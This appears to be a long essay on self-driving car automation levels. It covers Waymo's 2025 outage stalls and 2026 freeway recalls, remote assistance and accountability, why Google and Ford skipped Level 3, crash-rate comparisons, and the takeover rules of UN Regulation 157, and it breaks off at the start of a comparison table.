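On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut the power to almost a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a worker to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up. Some cars stopped with their hazard lights flashing and did not cross, while others stopped in the middle of the junction, Fortune (2025) reported.

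The consequences came out at a city hearing in March 2026. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, more than 1,500 Waymo taxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. If each car stalled once, that is roughly one stall for every five signals crossed. In at least 63 cases someone had to retrieve the car by hand. Stalled taxis delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo apologised, but declined to tell the supervisors how long its cars had obstructed traffic or its ratio of cars to remote workers.

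If 70 workers each take half a minute per request, they can answer 140 requests a minute. When 1,500 cars request help at the same moment, the last one waits almost 11 minutes, and it may need help again at the next dark junction. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, observed that some of the taxis were blocking one another, so workers may need to free them in a particular order. A system that treats every car separately cannot easily do that.

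A shared pool of workers can therefore run short when an event affects many cars at once. Level 3 cars avoid this problem because each has its own driver on standby. A private dual-mode vehicle keeps part of this advantage. Once it has stopped, its owner can wake up and drive it away if she is fit to drive, so nobody has to come and fetch it.

The failure was foreseeable. A year earlier, a committee advising the US Department of Transportation had warned that driverless cars could stop in dangerous places when a power cut or heavy phone traffic slowed their contact with human advisers. Smith (2026) quoted the warning to senators in *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record*. He credited Waymo for explaining what had happened but objected to its presenting the outage as extraordinary, since an earthquake or a regional failure of the phone network would be far worse. Waymo has since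 given its cars more information about outages so that they hesitate less at junctions where the traffic lights are out, and it told the hearing that it had set up a way to put urgent problems first.

### California's freeway bar

The cars in San Francisco stopped when they should have kept moving. On the freeways in 2026, Waymo had the opposite problem.

In June Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 taxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). On 5 November three more of its taxis entered an active closure on Highway 101, south of San Francisco. Another Waymo, on Highway 280, tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent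 hazard to public safety". It said the cars had kept entering construction zones despite corrective actions and restrictions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

Waymo then paused freeway driving everywhere, which affected five of its operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). On 19 November it filed two recalls covering all 4,488 of its cars (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). The first concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy when it announced the recall. The second concerned police officers directing traffic by hand, a weakness of automated cars that Missy Cummings had described to the Senate a decade earlier. The second recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly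 hidden from view. Waymo had finished updating the software for this problem on 6 November (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026).

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries when its cars drove into closed lanes, and by its own count its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but the road workers were still lucky. A car that drives into a closure has presumably not detected that it should stop or request help, so neither a safe stopping place nor a large remote staff would help.

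### Smith's floor for a safe stop

The San Francisco jams also bear on whether such cars are at Level 4. Smith argues that a car is at Level 4 if it keeps moving safely while it waits for advice, or reaches a minimal risk condition. If it instead pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, Level 3 is arguably the better label, because the car needs a person to get it out of danger.

The SAE definition makes this hard to settle because it lets the minimal risk condition vary with the fault, the road and the system's own abilities. In an essay for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (2022), Smith pointed out that if the minimal risk condition is whatever stop a system can manage, every system that reliably stops has achieved it. Even a car that can only stop in its lane would then count as Level 4, and Level 3 would no longer exist.

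Smith proposes splitting the term in two. The *attainable* condition is the best stop the car can make given everything that limits it, including faults in the automated system. The *expected* condition is the stop it should make given the road and the rest of the vehicle, with no allowance for weaknesses in the automated system. At a minimum, he says, the car should stop outside any live lane unless the road or the rest of the vehicle prevents it.

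| What happens | Attainable stop | Expected stop | Has the automated system failed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic | In the lane | In the lane | No |
| A blizzard makes a narrow road impassable | In the lane | In the lane | No |
| A collision with a deer destroys key sensors | In the lane | On the shoulder | Yes |

The maker of a Level 4 car promises that the system will reliably make the expected stop, which at Level 3 is the person's job. Smith accepts that a Level 4 system will sometimes fail, and that one failure need not mean the maker chose the wrong level. On this view, Waymo's taxis are still Level 4 after one day of failures, but a design that routinely waited for advice in live lanes would not be. He also admits that it is hard to decide where the automated system ends and the rest of the vehicle begins. The brakes, for example, could belong to either.

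The unlit traffic lights in San Francisco did not physically prevent a working car from crossing or pulling over, although the gridlock around them may have. At least the first cars to stop in the junctions therefore failed Smith's minimum standard. The standard would also make it easier to compare dual-mode vehicles with Level 3 cars, because makers could no longer meet the stricter level by calling any stop safe.

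### Is the remote worker a human fallback?

The companies answer that their systems do all the driving, even while a worker advises them, and can reject the advice. Waymo wrote in its letter that remote assistance is not meant to prevent collisions, and that a car that loses contact can still drive to a suitable place and pull over. In 2025 the testing company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme and confirmed that it followed the best practice for remote assistance set out by the industry safety consortium AVSC (2023). In San Francisco, however, Waymo blamed slow answers more than lost connections, and a rule for lost contact does not help a car that is still connected and waiting its turn for an answer.

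Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of automated cars for about 30 years, thinks that the title "assistant" obscures the fact that the person is still a driver. In *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, he imagines a tram whose driver runs a red light and is plainly responsible. He moves the driver to a remote centre, then replaces the pedals with "stop" and "go" buttons. Next the tram drives itself and prompts the person only when its software cannot read the light reliably. Finally the company changes the job title to "remote assistant" without changing the machinery. Koopman cannot find the step at which the person stops being a driver. He concludes that anyone whose advice is very likely to change how a vehicle moves in a way that affects safety owes other road users a duty of care.

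On 12 January 2026, a Waymo taxi in Austin met a school bus that had its red lights on and its stop signs out. Slides by Koopman (2026) show that the car prompted a worker in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered no, and the taxi drove past. Three human drivers had also passed the bus. In January 2024, another Waymo had run a red light after a wrong command from a worker, and a moped rider fell, apparently while reacting to the car.

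Being able to reject advice does not protect the car against this kind of mistake. The car can refuse a path with a cyclist in it because it can detect the cyclist. It asked about the bus because it could not tell for itself, so it had no good grounds for overruling the answer.

Koopman suggests in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a Waymo requesting help might count as a Level 2 car for a few tens of seconds. That goes too far, because a Level 2 driver must watch everything, while the remote worker only answers a question and the car keeps monitoring for collisions. The worker in Michigan did, however, make the crucial decision.

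Remote assistance does bring human judgement back into the fallback, but it need not bring back the deadline, which is the worst feature of Level 3. The remote worker is awake, at a desk and trained for the question, and if the car is waiting in a safe place, a slow answer only causes delay. If the car is waiting in a live lane, somebody has to move it before another driver hits it or an ambulance needs to get through. That person is in effect a human fallback, and is less likely to act in time than someone sitting in the car.

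### Who is in control of the arrangement

The remote worker is the easiest person to blame. Workers know that they must answer correctly, and Waymo suspends their certification at once if they make a mistake. If the pictures from Austin were clear, the worker deserves some blame for the answer. But a worker sees one scene for a few seconds and doesn't control when the car requests help, where it waits or how many other cars are in the queue. Blaming the worker for a jam like the one in San Francisco would make a moral crumple zone of someone who was not in the car.

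The designers chose to have the car request confirmation at dark traffic signals and to let it wait where it was. The operator, the company that runs the fleet, chose how many people to employ and when to take the cars off the road. Waymo both designs and operates its cars, and Smith treats such a company as their driver, acting through both machines and people. That works for deciding who pays, but tracing requires a particular person.

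The best candidate is a manager at the operator who knows how the fallback works and can withdraw cars before the fallback is overwhelmed. Zoox says it monitors how busy its remote workers are and makes fewer taxis available when necessary. The manager would need that kind of power. Waymo also suspended its service during the outage, but only after many of its cars had stalled.

Remote support would be harder to provide for private dual-mode vehicles than for a fleet. One company might design the system and another run the remote centre, while the owner decides when the car travels. Nobody could call a hundred thousand private cars back to a depot, so the centre would need staff every night until the last of them was off the road.

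## Why Google, Ford and others said they would skip Level 3

In 2012, engineers on the Google project that became Waymo were close to offering commuters a car that drove itself on the motorway and left the rest of the driving to them. Google gave up on that product after filming its own employees in such cars. Ford and Volvo later said they would also skip Level 3. All three gave much the same reason, that a carmaker cannot rely on people to take over quickly from a car that usually drives well.

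### Google's commuters

Astro Teller, the head of Google X, the company's research arm, recalled that in the autumn of 2012 the team thought its work was done because its car could drive itself safely on highways. His account appeared in a Wall Street Journal article excerpted in Afflictor's *The Cars Performed Flawlessly. The People Did Not* (2015).

Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (October 2015), written when the project still belonged to Google, gives the company's own account of what happened next. Google employees volunteered to borrow Lexus cars for the motorway part of their commute. They drove to the motorway and merged by hand, then settled into one lane and switched the system on. Google told them that the technology was at an early stage and that they had to pay attention all the time, ready to take over at any moment. They signed forms promising to do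 so, and they knew they would be on camera.

The volunteers liked the cars. One woman found she had the energy to exercise and cook dinner for her family, and a man who loved driving his sports car enjoyed letting the Lexus drive the dull part of his commute. But they did not pay attention as they had promised. At 65 mph (105 km/h), one of them turned around to search the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone. The engineers spent some time looking for ways to keep drivers engaged, then decided to develop cars that needed no human intervention.

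Two years later the company showed reporters some of the videos. Employees napped, put on makeup and fiddled with their phones at up to 56 mph (90 km/h), according to the Reuters report *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (Dave, 2017). "What we found was pretty scary," said John Krafcik, Waymo's chief executive. He explained that people found it hard to take over because they had lost track of what was happening around them. Earlier that year he had told Bloomberg that Level 3 "may turn out to be a myth".

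Two former Google engineers described employees climbing into the back seat, climbing out of an open window and kissing while the car drove, according to a New York Times article reprinted by Arkansas Online (2017). A Waymo spokesman disputed any account that went beyond what Chris Urmson, the project's former head, had described. But according to the blogger dshr (2017), the spokesman agreed that the search for the laptop and other "egregious" acts had helped to end the experiment.

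These accounts differ on timing. Google's 2015 report dates the trial to autumn 2012, whereas Waymo's spokeswoman told Reuters that the filmed tests took place in 2013. A Google executive quoted in The Robot Report recalled that the team had seen enough after three months, while Krafcik said that the company made its decision a couple of days after the napping incident. These accounts could all be true if the trial ran into 2013. Krafcik joined only in 2015, though, so his account is second-hand.

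### How much the trial proves

Google's 2015 report does not give the number of volunteers. The best figure comes from Urmson, who told a conference that 140 Google employees had tested the cars, according to Fortune (2016). Urmson also described a Porsche owner who had called the project "stupid" and later did not want to give the test car back. This is probably the sports-car owner in the 2015 report. If so, the 140 employees were the commuters.

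The trial is weak as research. Google did not publish how often people looked away, how long they took to regain control, or how they compared with employees driving their own cars, some of whom presumably also look at their phones. If exactly one of the 140 fell asleep, that is 0.7 per cent, but with so few people the true share could be from about 0.02 to 4 per cent.

In another way, the evidence is stronger than it looks, because ordinary owners would probably do worse than the volunteers. The Google executive said the volunteers had sat through long training sessions in which they were implored to pay attention at all times. They had also signed a promise, and their employer was filming them. Ordinary owners would have none of these reasons to behave.

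The main difficulty is that Google gave its volunteers a Level 2 driver's job, and the executive compared the system to Tesla's. In a comment under a later post, *The Handoff Problem (Updated)*, dshr (2026) distinguishes two kinds of handover. In a "positive" handover the computer detects a problem and passes control to the person, while in a "negative" one the person detects the problem and takes control. The volunteer with the laptop was in no state to manage a negative handover, but Level 3 relies mainly on positive ones.

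Krafcik nevertheless concluded from the videos that it was unsafe to have drivers take over when an alert sounded. That is a reasonable guess, since someone reaching into the back seat would also be slow to answer an alert, but nobody has published results from the trial that test it. Google's 2015 report relied on outside research for takeover times. In one study drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely, and in another some took up to 17 seconds, during which a car at 65 mph travels almost 500 metres. The trial is better evidence against Level 2, which carmakers went on to sell in large numbers, than against Level 3.

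### Ford's car without a steering wheel

In a press release reproduced by Electrek (2016), Ford announced on 16 August 2016 that it would have a "fully autonomous SAE level 4-capable" vehicle ready for ride sharing in 2021. The car would have no steering wheel or pedals. Ford planned to use it first for commercial ride services and to sell self-driving cars to private owners later.

In *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021 (Update)*, Durbin (2016) reports that Raj Nair, Ford's chief technical officer, told the Associated Press, "We abandoned the stepping-stone approach of driver-assist technologies." Ford would go on improving aids such as automatic emergency braking. But Nair considered it dangerous for a car to drive itself and then hand control back when it met an obstacle, because Ford's engineers had not found a way to keep drivers ready. Dillon Blake, a consultant,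 compared Ford's plan to going all in at a Las Vegas casino and warned that a company that works in steps can make corrections along the way.

Six months later, Bloomberg published the best-known story about Ford, reprinted in Insurance Journal as *Snoozing While Cruising Argues for Full Autonomy in Vehicles* (2017). It reported that engineers monitoring the company's test cars had been dozing off. Ford had tried bells, buzzers, warning lights, vibrating seats and shaking steering wheels, and had put a second engineer in the car to watch the first.

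Ford denied that its engineers had fallen asleep. Bloomberg quoted Nair as saying that trained engineers came to trust the car "more and more" and to feel that they need not pay attention, but the claim that they dozed off is in the reporter's words. Ford's denial, quoted in *Ford Denies Report That Engineers Are Dozing In Self-Driving Test Cars* (Brzozowski, 2017), did not mention the alarms. In it, Ford conceded that a high level of automation "could provide a false sense of security" and make it hard for a driver to regain full awareness. Hua and colleagues, among others, have cited the sleeping as fact, but only the loss of attention is undisputed.

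Ford's engineers, like Google's volunteers, were supervising the car, so their lapses are also better evidence about Level 2 than about Level 3. Ford had tested cameras that tracked drivers' eyes and faces to check that they were alert, and the reminders became so frequent that, in Nair's words, the car was "yelling at you all the time". A Level 3 car doesn't need to give these reminders while it is driving normally, because the driver is allowed to look away.

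Most carmakers disagreed with Ford at the time. Audi, BMW and Mercedes-Benz were planning cars that would give the driver about ten seconds' notice to take over. Nidhi Kalra of the research organisation RAND told a congressional hearing that some evidence suggested Level 3 might increase crashes, though not enough to justify a ban.

### Volvo's plan, and the missing manual mode

Of the 2017 plans, Volvo's was closest to the philosophers' dual-mode vehicle. Håkan Samuelsson, the company's chief executive, told Bloomberg that Volvo would introduce a self-driving system in 2020 that needed no human intervention. The steering wheel of its XC90, a large family car, would tuck away in the automated mode and return when the owner wanted to drive. Samuelsson imagined someone using the car as an office in the morning and driving it on a country road in the evening, without entering the "no-man's land"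 between the two modes.

Samuelsson also made the strongest claim about handovers, that a distracted person needs two minutes or more to take over. The driving experiments do not support a figure that high. Even in the simulator study by Merat and others, drivers reached stable control within 40 seconds. At 130 km/h, a car travels 4.3 kilometres in two minutes, so a maker who believed Samuelsson's figure would have to rule out unplanned handovers.

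The XC90 with the retracting wheel did not go on sale in 2020. Tensor has more recently planned a car with a similar feature, a folding wheel.

Google and Ford skipped Level 3 and also planned vehicles in which passengers would do none of the driving. After the commuter trial, Google's designers built a small prototype called Firefly that had no steering wheel or pedals, according to a history by X, formerly Google X. In 2017, passengers in Waymo's minivans had two driving controls, a button to start the ride and another to request that the car pull over. Ford's planned taxi would also have given passengers no way to drive.

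Waymo's experience therefore cannot show whether private owners of a dual-mode vehicle would switch safely between driving and sleeping. The car that Google tested in 2012 was closer to the philosophers' proposal. Volunteers drove it to the motorway by hand, and it would have been a dual-mode vehicle in the strict sense if Google had given the motorway system its own fallback, but Google chose to remove the controls instead.

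Other taxi companies have also gone straight to Level 4. Motional and Uber began carrying passengers in Las Vegas with nobody at the wheel on 2 December 2026, according to Walford. He also cites an actuarial study's forecast that highly automated cars will remain a small share of privately owned vehicles for the next decade. Stellantis, the owner of Chrysler, has dropped Level 3 but has not moved to a higher level. Reuters reported that it shelved its programme because of high costs, technical difficulties and doubts about customer demand. According to Levin, in *Ford's Next-Generation Hands-Free System Aims To Take On Tesla FSD*, Stellantis was among the carmakers working in December 2026 on systems to rival Tesla's, which drive from door to door under the driver's supervision.

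### Safety, liability and selling rides

Google's decision is hard to explain without a concern for safety, though not every company's safety argument should be taken at face value. Krafcik said that the company had seen the motorway system as a quick way to get on the market, and Teller's account suggests that it was almost ready. Google gave up that product and took on a much harder problem. Waymo did not open its public taxi service in Phoenix until 2020.

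Google's 2015 report also gives another motive, the chance to help everyone get around, including people who cannot drive. *Green lights for our self-driving vehicle prototypes* (Urmson, 2015) describes the aim as a vehicle that could "shoulder the entire burden of driving". A blind person could not use a Level 3 car, however safely it hands over control.

Ford's motives are harder to separate, because it announced the taxi business and made the safety argument on the same day. A taxi company has little use for Level 3, because it would have to buy expensive sensors and still pay someone to sit behind the wheel in case the car needs help. A firm that wants to sell rides without drivers would skip Level 3 even if every handover were safe.

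Mark Fields, then Ford's chief executive, expected buyers to wonder why they had paid extra for automation "if I have to be alert and pay attention". That objection applies better to Level 2 than to Level 3.

Liability could attract carmakers to Level 3, though it might seem a reason to avoid it. Joe Vitale of the consultancy Deloitte told Bloomberg that manufacturers would probably regard the driver as responsible once the car had sounded an alert, though Vitale doubted that regulators would readily agree. A company that removes the standby driver loses that defence. Volvo promised to take responsibility for any crash caused by its self-driving cars. "Either you are responsible or you are not," Samuelsson said. A taxi company gives up less by making that promise, since it owns the cars and could hardly blame a passenger in the back seat.

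A taxi company can also provide remote help more easily than a company that has sold its cars to the public. The blogger dshr estimates that Tesla, with 1.1 million customers for its driver assistance, would need almost 2,000 remote workers to copy Waymo's approach, even if those customers used the system only 5 per cent as much as Waymo uses a taxi. At Waymo's February 2026 staffing level of one worker for every 43 cars, Tesla would need about 1,300. Both figures assume that Tesla's cars would need help as rarely as Waymo's do, an assumption that favours Tesla.

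### Ford returns to the stepping stones

In February 2017 Ford promised to invest $1 billion over five years in Argo AI, a start-up that was to develop Ford's self-driving system. Ford never launched the taxi without a steering wheel that it had promised for 2021. That year it launched BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways.

Ford withdrew its support from Argo AI in October 2022. According to Hawkins (2022), one reason it gave was that driver assistance would pay off sooner. Ford then hired staff from Argo to form a subsidiary called Latitude AI, which develops driver assistance and more automated systems.

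In January 2026, Ford announced a Level 3 system for 2028. It will work on certain highways for an extra fee that Ford has not yet set, according to Claims Journal's *Ford Will Offer Its First Eyes-Off Driver-Assistance System in 2028* (2026). The car will use laser scanners and other sensors. Carscoops noted that Ford had confidently predicted in 2016 that it would skip Level 3 entirely.

The plan still stood in December, when Ford presented the next version of BlueCruise for an electric pickup, the Fathom, which will start at $28,350 and go on sale in 2027. 中财网's *福特2.8万电动皮卡自研AI驾驶系统 成本降30%普及高端辅助* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, also gives 2028 as the date for Level 3. At first the pickup will steer itself from the motorway's entry ramp to the exit, with the driver watching. In Lichtenberg's *‘The price is really the point’* (2026), Sammy Omari, who runs driver assistance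 at Ford, defended the gradual approach by pointing out that the average Ford truck buyer is 55. Lichtenberg describes the strategy as supervised automation sold one step at a time, which is very close to the approach Nair said Ford had abandoned.

Fields turned out to be wrong about the customers. Ford charges $495 a year for the current BlueCruise, and drivers have used it for more than a billion miles, although they have to pay attention the whole time. Nair's worry about drivers was better founded. In February and March 2024, two Fords using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at highway speed, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia, and both crashes were fatal. The NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, examined them together. Two crashes do not show that BlueCruise is more dangerous than driving by hand, but Ford's engineers had been afraid that drivers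 would fail to notice a stopped car ahead.

Ford's change of course suggests that its earlier safety argument alone was not enough to keep a carmaker out of Level 3 once the alternative had become slow and expensive. The change does not refute that argument, because a quicker return on investment has no bearing on whether people can take over safely. Blake's warning about going all in also looks sensible in hindsight, at least for a company whose main business is selling cars to drivers.

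### Waymo's crash record

Waymo stayed with its decision, and by the spring of 2026 it was giving half a million paid rides a week. In November 2026 Fortune reported the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to that June. Waymo found that its cars had been in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

Waymo has an interest in that result, so an outside study is useful. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Level 4 cars with human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. The main problem was that the federal government required companies to report even trivial scrapes, while ordinary drivers often don't tell the police about crashes that injure someone.

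Teoh and colleagues started with 977 incidents reported between July 2021 and December 2024. They removed those that happened off public roads, during manual driving or without a real crash, and two with incomplete descriptions. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had not had expensive sensors or a famous name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, of which 64 involved a Waymo car with no driver. They then compared those 64 with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same urban areas, leaving out freeways, where Waymo did not yet operate without a driver.

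| Urban area | Waymo's driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human drivers' crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 |

Overall, Waymo's crash rate was 68 per cent lower than the human rate, and its rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower. The result hardly changes when we allow for the heavy weight of Los Angeles in the combined human rate, where people drive a lot and Waymo drove little. At the human rate for each area, Waymo's cars would have had about 192 crashes over the miles they drove. They had 64, which is 67 per cent fewer.

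The advantage varied by city. It was only 35 per cent in San Francisco, and two crashes in Austin are too few to support any conclusion. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, as one would expect of a system that phones do not distract.

Deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective, and the companies had blacked out parts of nearly all the descriptions. Teoh and colleagues checked their judgements against whether the police had become involved. The police had become involved in 68 per cent of the crashes marked "yes", 42 per cent of those marked "maybe" and 16 per cent of the rest, so the judgements were at least consistent. The mileage came from Waymo, the only company to publish it, so any error in it would affect the outside study as well as Waymo's own.

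Some of the difference in injuries has nothing to do with driving. In 31 of the 64 crashes the Waymo car was empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. If crashes of empty cars had injured people as often as crashes of occupied ones, the reduction would be roughly 74 per cent instead of 81. Waymo's cars may also have driven on easier roads. Nearly half of their crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph (40 km/h) or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human drivers' crashes. Teoh and colleagues could not correct for this because they had no mileage by speed limit. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so Waymo's advantage over a sober, careful driver would be smaller.

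None of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study, with or without passengers, was fatal. But human drivers average only about one fatal crash in 50 million miles, so a fleet no safer than they are would have about a one in three chance of having none over that distance. The evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer ordinary crashes is much better than the evidence about fatal ones.

The result also applies to Waymo, not to Level 4 in general. General Motors' subsidiary Cruise had also skipped the driver on standby. It had 41 driverless crashes that Teoh and colleagues thought a person might have reported, but it published no mileage, so they could not calculate a rate. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

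The most useful evidence for choosing between Level 3 and Level 4 would compare the two kinds of car on the same roads. Waymo and the IIHS both used human drivers as the benchmark, and the IIHS left out freeways, where the commuter would use either kind of automation. Waymo's record makes it much more plausible that a car can do without a standby driver in a city, but it doesn't show whether the commuter would be safer on a freeway asleep in a Level 4 car or answering emails in a Level 3 one.

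## Level 3 cars on the road and the case for keeping them

Honda, Mercedes-Benz and BMW have sold cars with a Level 3 feature, each limited to fairly slow traffic on motorways. By late 2026 Mercedes-Benz had left the feature out of its newest models and was promoting a Level 2 system instead. Defenders of Level 3 have long warned of this outcome, in which buyers who cannot get a car that lets them look away get one they have to supervise.

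### What the United Nations regulation requires

Outside the United States, the main rules for these features are in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers what it calls automated lane keeping systems. The regulation came into force in January 2021, and UN treaty records list 57 parties to it.

The system may run only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. While it is on, it must do all the driving, including stopping behind a stationary vehicle from any speed it operates at. In January 2023 the speed limit rose from 60 to 130 km/h for systems that can change lanes while stopping, and stayed at 60 km/h for the rest.

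The car also has to check that the driver can take over. It issues a takeover request if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. It also looks for signs such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls, and warns the driver unless it has detected at least two different signs in the past 30 seconds. If the driver doesn't respond suitably within 15 seconds of the warning, it issues a takeover request.

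These checks can establish that the driver is awake, but not that she knows what the traffic is doing, which Level 3 doesn't require her to know. At the takeover, if she responds just by taking hold of the wheel, the system also confirms that she is looking at the road or the mirrors, or has turned her head towards the driving, before it switches off. This safeguard is sensible, but its threshold is low, since drivers' gaze takes at least 15 seconds to return to normal.

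How much notice she gets depends on the event. If the event is known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it if she does nothing. Under the regulation, roadworks, fallen loads and missing lane markings are unplanned events, and the car must issue the request as soon as it detects them. In either case, the car keeps driving after the request and must wait at least 10 seconds before beginning its automatic stop.

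This rule is slightly weaker than a requirement to give drivers 10 seconds, which is how Hua and colleagues, among others, describe it. The driver has the full 10 seconds when the system is working but has reached a limit. After a severe failure, the car may begin to stop at once, and the regulation allows for the possibility that the system may then no longer meet its other requirements.

The regulation forbids the car from dropping automatically into a Level 2 mode when the driver takes over, which should help prevent the kind of mode confusion seen in the Gothenburg experiment. Emergency braking must stay on, and the car may also reduce its steering support gradually, but does not have to. Both can help the driver in the dangerous half-minute after a takeover.

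### One unanswered takeover request

Suppose the commuter has a car approved for 130 km/h and is answering emails on its built-in screen, wearing noise-cancelling headphones. The car detects that morning's unmapped roadworks. The table is based on the car holding its speed for 10 seconds and then braking at 4 metres per second squared, the regulation's normal maximum for an automatic stop. The last column shows the same sequence for a car in a traffic jam.

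| Time after the request | What happens | Distance from 130 km/h | Distance from 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | A visual signal appears, with a sound or vibration, and the emails disappear from the screen | 0 m | 0 m |
| 4 s, at the latest | The alert becomes stronger and includes vibration | 144 m | 67 m |
| 10 s, at the earliest | The automatic stop begins and the hazard lights come on | 361 m | 167 m |
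| 14 s | The slower car has stopped | – | 201 m |
| 19 s | The faster car has stopped | 524 m | – |

The commuter may not notice the chime, but she is unlikely to miss her emails disappearing. But if she were reading them on her phone, they would stay on the screen, and she would have to rely on the vibration.

If the car first detects the cones from 300 metres away, it cannot hold 130 km/h for 10 seconds without reaching them. The regulation allows it to slow down during the request and requires it to stop for a blocked lane whether or not anyone has responded. The 10-second minimum delay before the automatic stop does not prevent the car from braking for an obstacle.

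Once the stop begins, the faster car looks for the safest place it can reach. If there is a free shoulder, it normally waits three seconds before starting to move over, and it should aim not to make a car approaching in the next lane brake harder than 3.7 metres per second squared. A car limited to 60 km/h does not have to be able to change lanes and may stop where it is. After the car stops, the system switches off. The hazard lights keep flashing, and the car stays where it is until somebody drives it away.

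A driver who faints is a harder case, because the car may not detect it immediately. It could take 30 seconds to determine that she is unavailable, warn her for 15 seconds and then wait another 10 before starting to brake. At 130 km/h it would cover about 2.1 kilometres between her last sign of being awake and a standstill. That distance is less alarming than it sounds because the system would be driving throughout, whereas an ordinary car would have nobody in control once its driver fainted.

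### Is a car that stops itself still at Level 3?

Under the regulation, either the person or the machine is driving at every point in this sequence, unless the system fails severely. This seems inconsistent with the definition of Level 3, in which the person is the fallback.

Critics of the SAE standard's 2016 edition pressed this point. They read it as assuming that the system would switch off a suitable time after the takeover request. If the driver had not responded by then, nobody would be driving. They compared this with other possible designs:

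- In the timed design, the car asks the driver to take over within a set number of seconds, then switches off regardless.
- In the confirmed design, the car switches off only when it has confirmed that the driver is driving. Otherwise it tries to reach a safe stop itself.
- In the veto design, the driver may refuse, and the car then tries to reach a safe stop. If she says nothing, it switches off when the time runs out.
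- In the immediate design, the car tells her to take over at once and switches off shortly afterwards.

Let *u* be the chance that the driver takes over, *A* the value of a successful takeover, *B* the value of the car's own attempt to stop, and *C* the cost of having nobody in control. The expected value of the timed design is

*u* × *A* − (1 − *u*) × *C*,

and that of the confirmed design is

*u* × *A* + (1 − *u*) × *B*.

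The confirmed design is better by (1 − *u*) × (*B* + *C*), which is positive whenever drivers sometimes fail to respond and the car's own stop is better than nobody driving. The veto design ranks second because it has this advantage only with drivers who refuse. The immediate design ranks last because drivers with less time take over less often and less well.

The comparison assumes that drivers are equally likely to respond under each of the first three designs, but an automatic stop might make them less likely to. Someone who knows that the car will stop by itself may decide to finish her email, which would lower *u*. The confirmed design would probably still be best, because *C*, the cost of a car travelling at motorway speed with nobody driving, is very large.

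The critics also asked whether the car should brake gently when it issues the request, to give the driver more time and make her more likely to respond. If braking raises the chance of a takeover from *u* to *u*′, the confirmed design gains

(*u*′ − *u*) × (*A* − *B*).

This is positive only if the driver would handle the situation better than the car. If the car's own stop is safer, getting more drivers to take over reduces safety. Once *B* is as large as *A*, there is no longer a safety reason for the car to call the driver. The formula leaves out other benefits of braking, such as making any crash less severe.

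They proposed two ways to fix the definition. SAE could restore a category from its 2014 edition and place it between Levels 3 and 4. A car in that category alerts the driver several seconds ahead but can reach a minimal risk condition if the driver does not respond. Or SAE could revise Level 3 so that the system handles the situation when the driver fails to. SAE's 2021 edition still does not require a Level 3 car to stop itself, but Regulation 157 does, so regulators have in practice adopted the second proposal for the cars it covers.

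Whether the result is Level 4 depends on how safe the stop is. A Level 4 car must always be able to reach a minimal risk condition, but Regulation 157 requires only the safest stop achievable in the circumstances, which may be in a live lane if the car lacks the ability to change lanes. By Bryant Walker Smith's standard, a system that stops in its lane beside an empty shoulder has not made the stop expected of Level 4. The slower cars are therefore still Level 3 in substance. A 130 km/h car that nearly always reached the shoulder would be very close to Level 4, with its maker keeping the driver for the remaining cases.

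The Level 3 label may soon matter less to regulators. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported the adoption of common safety requirements for automated driving systems in June. A proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) would exempt lane-keeping systems approved under the new rules from Regulation 157.

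### The systems that carmakers have sold

Audi announced a Level 3 feature for traffic jams with its A8 saloon in 2017, but never switched it on for customers and dropped it in 2020. Honda was the first to offer customers a Level 3 car, in Japan in 2021, but leased out only 100. The table draws mainly on the comparison by Hua and colleagues.

| | Honda Traffic Jam Pilot | Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot | BMW Personal Pilot |
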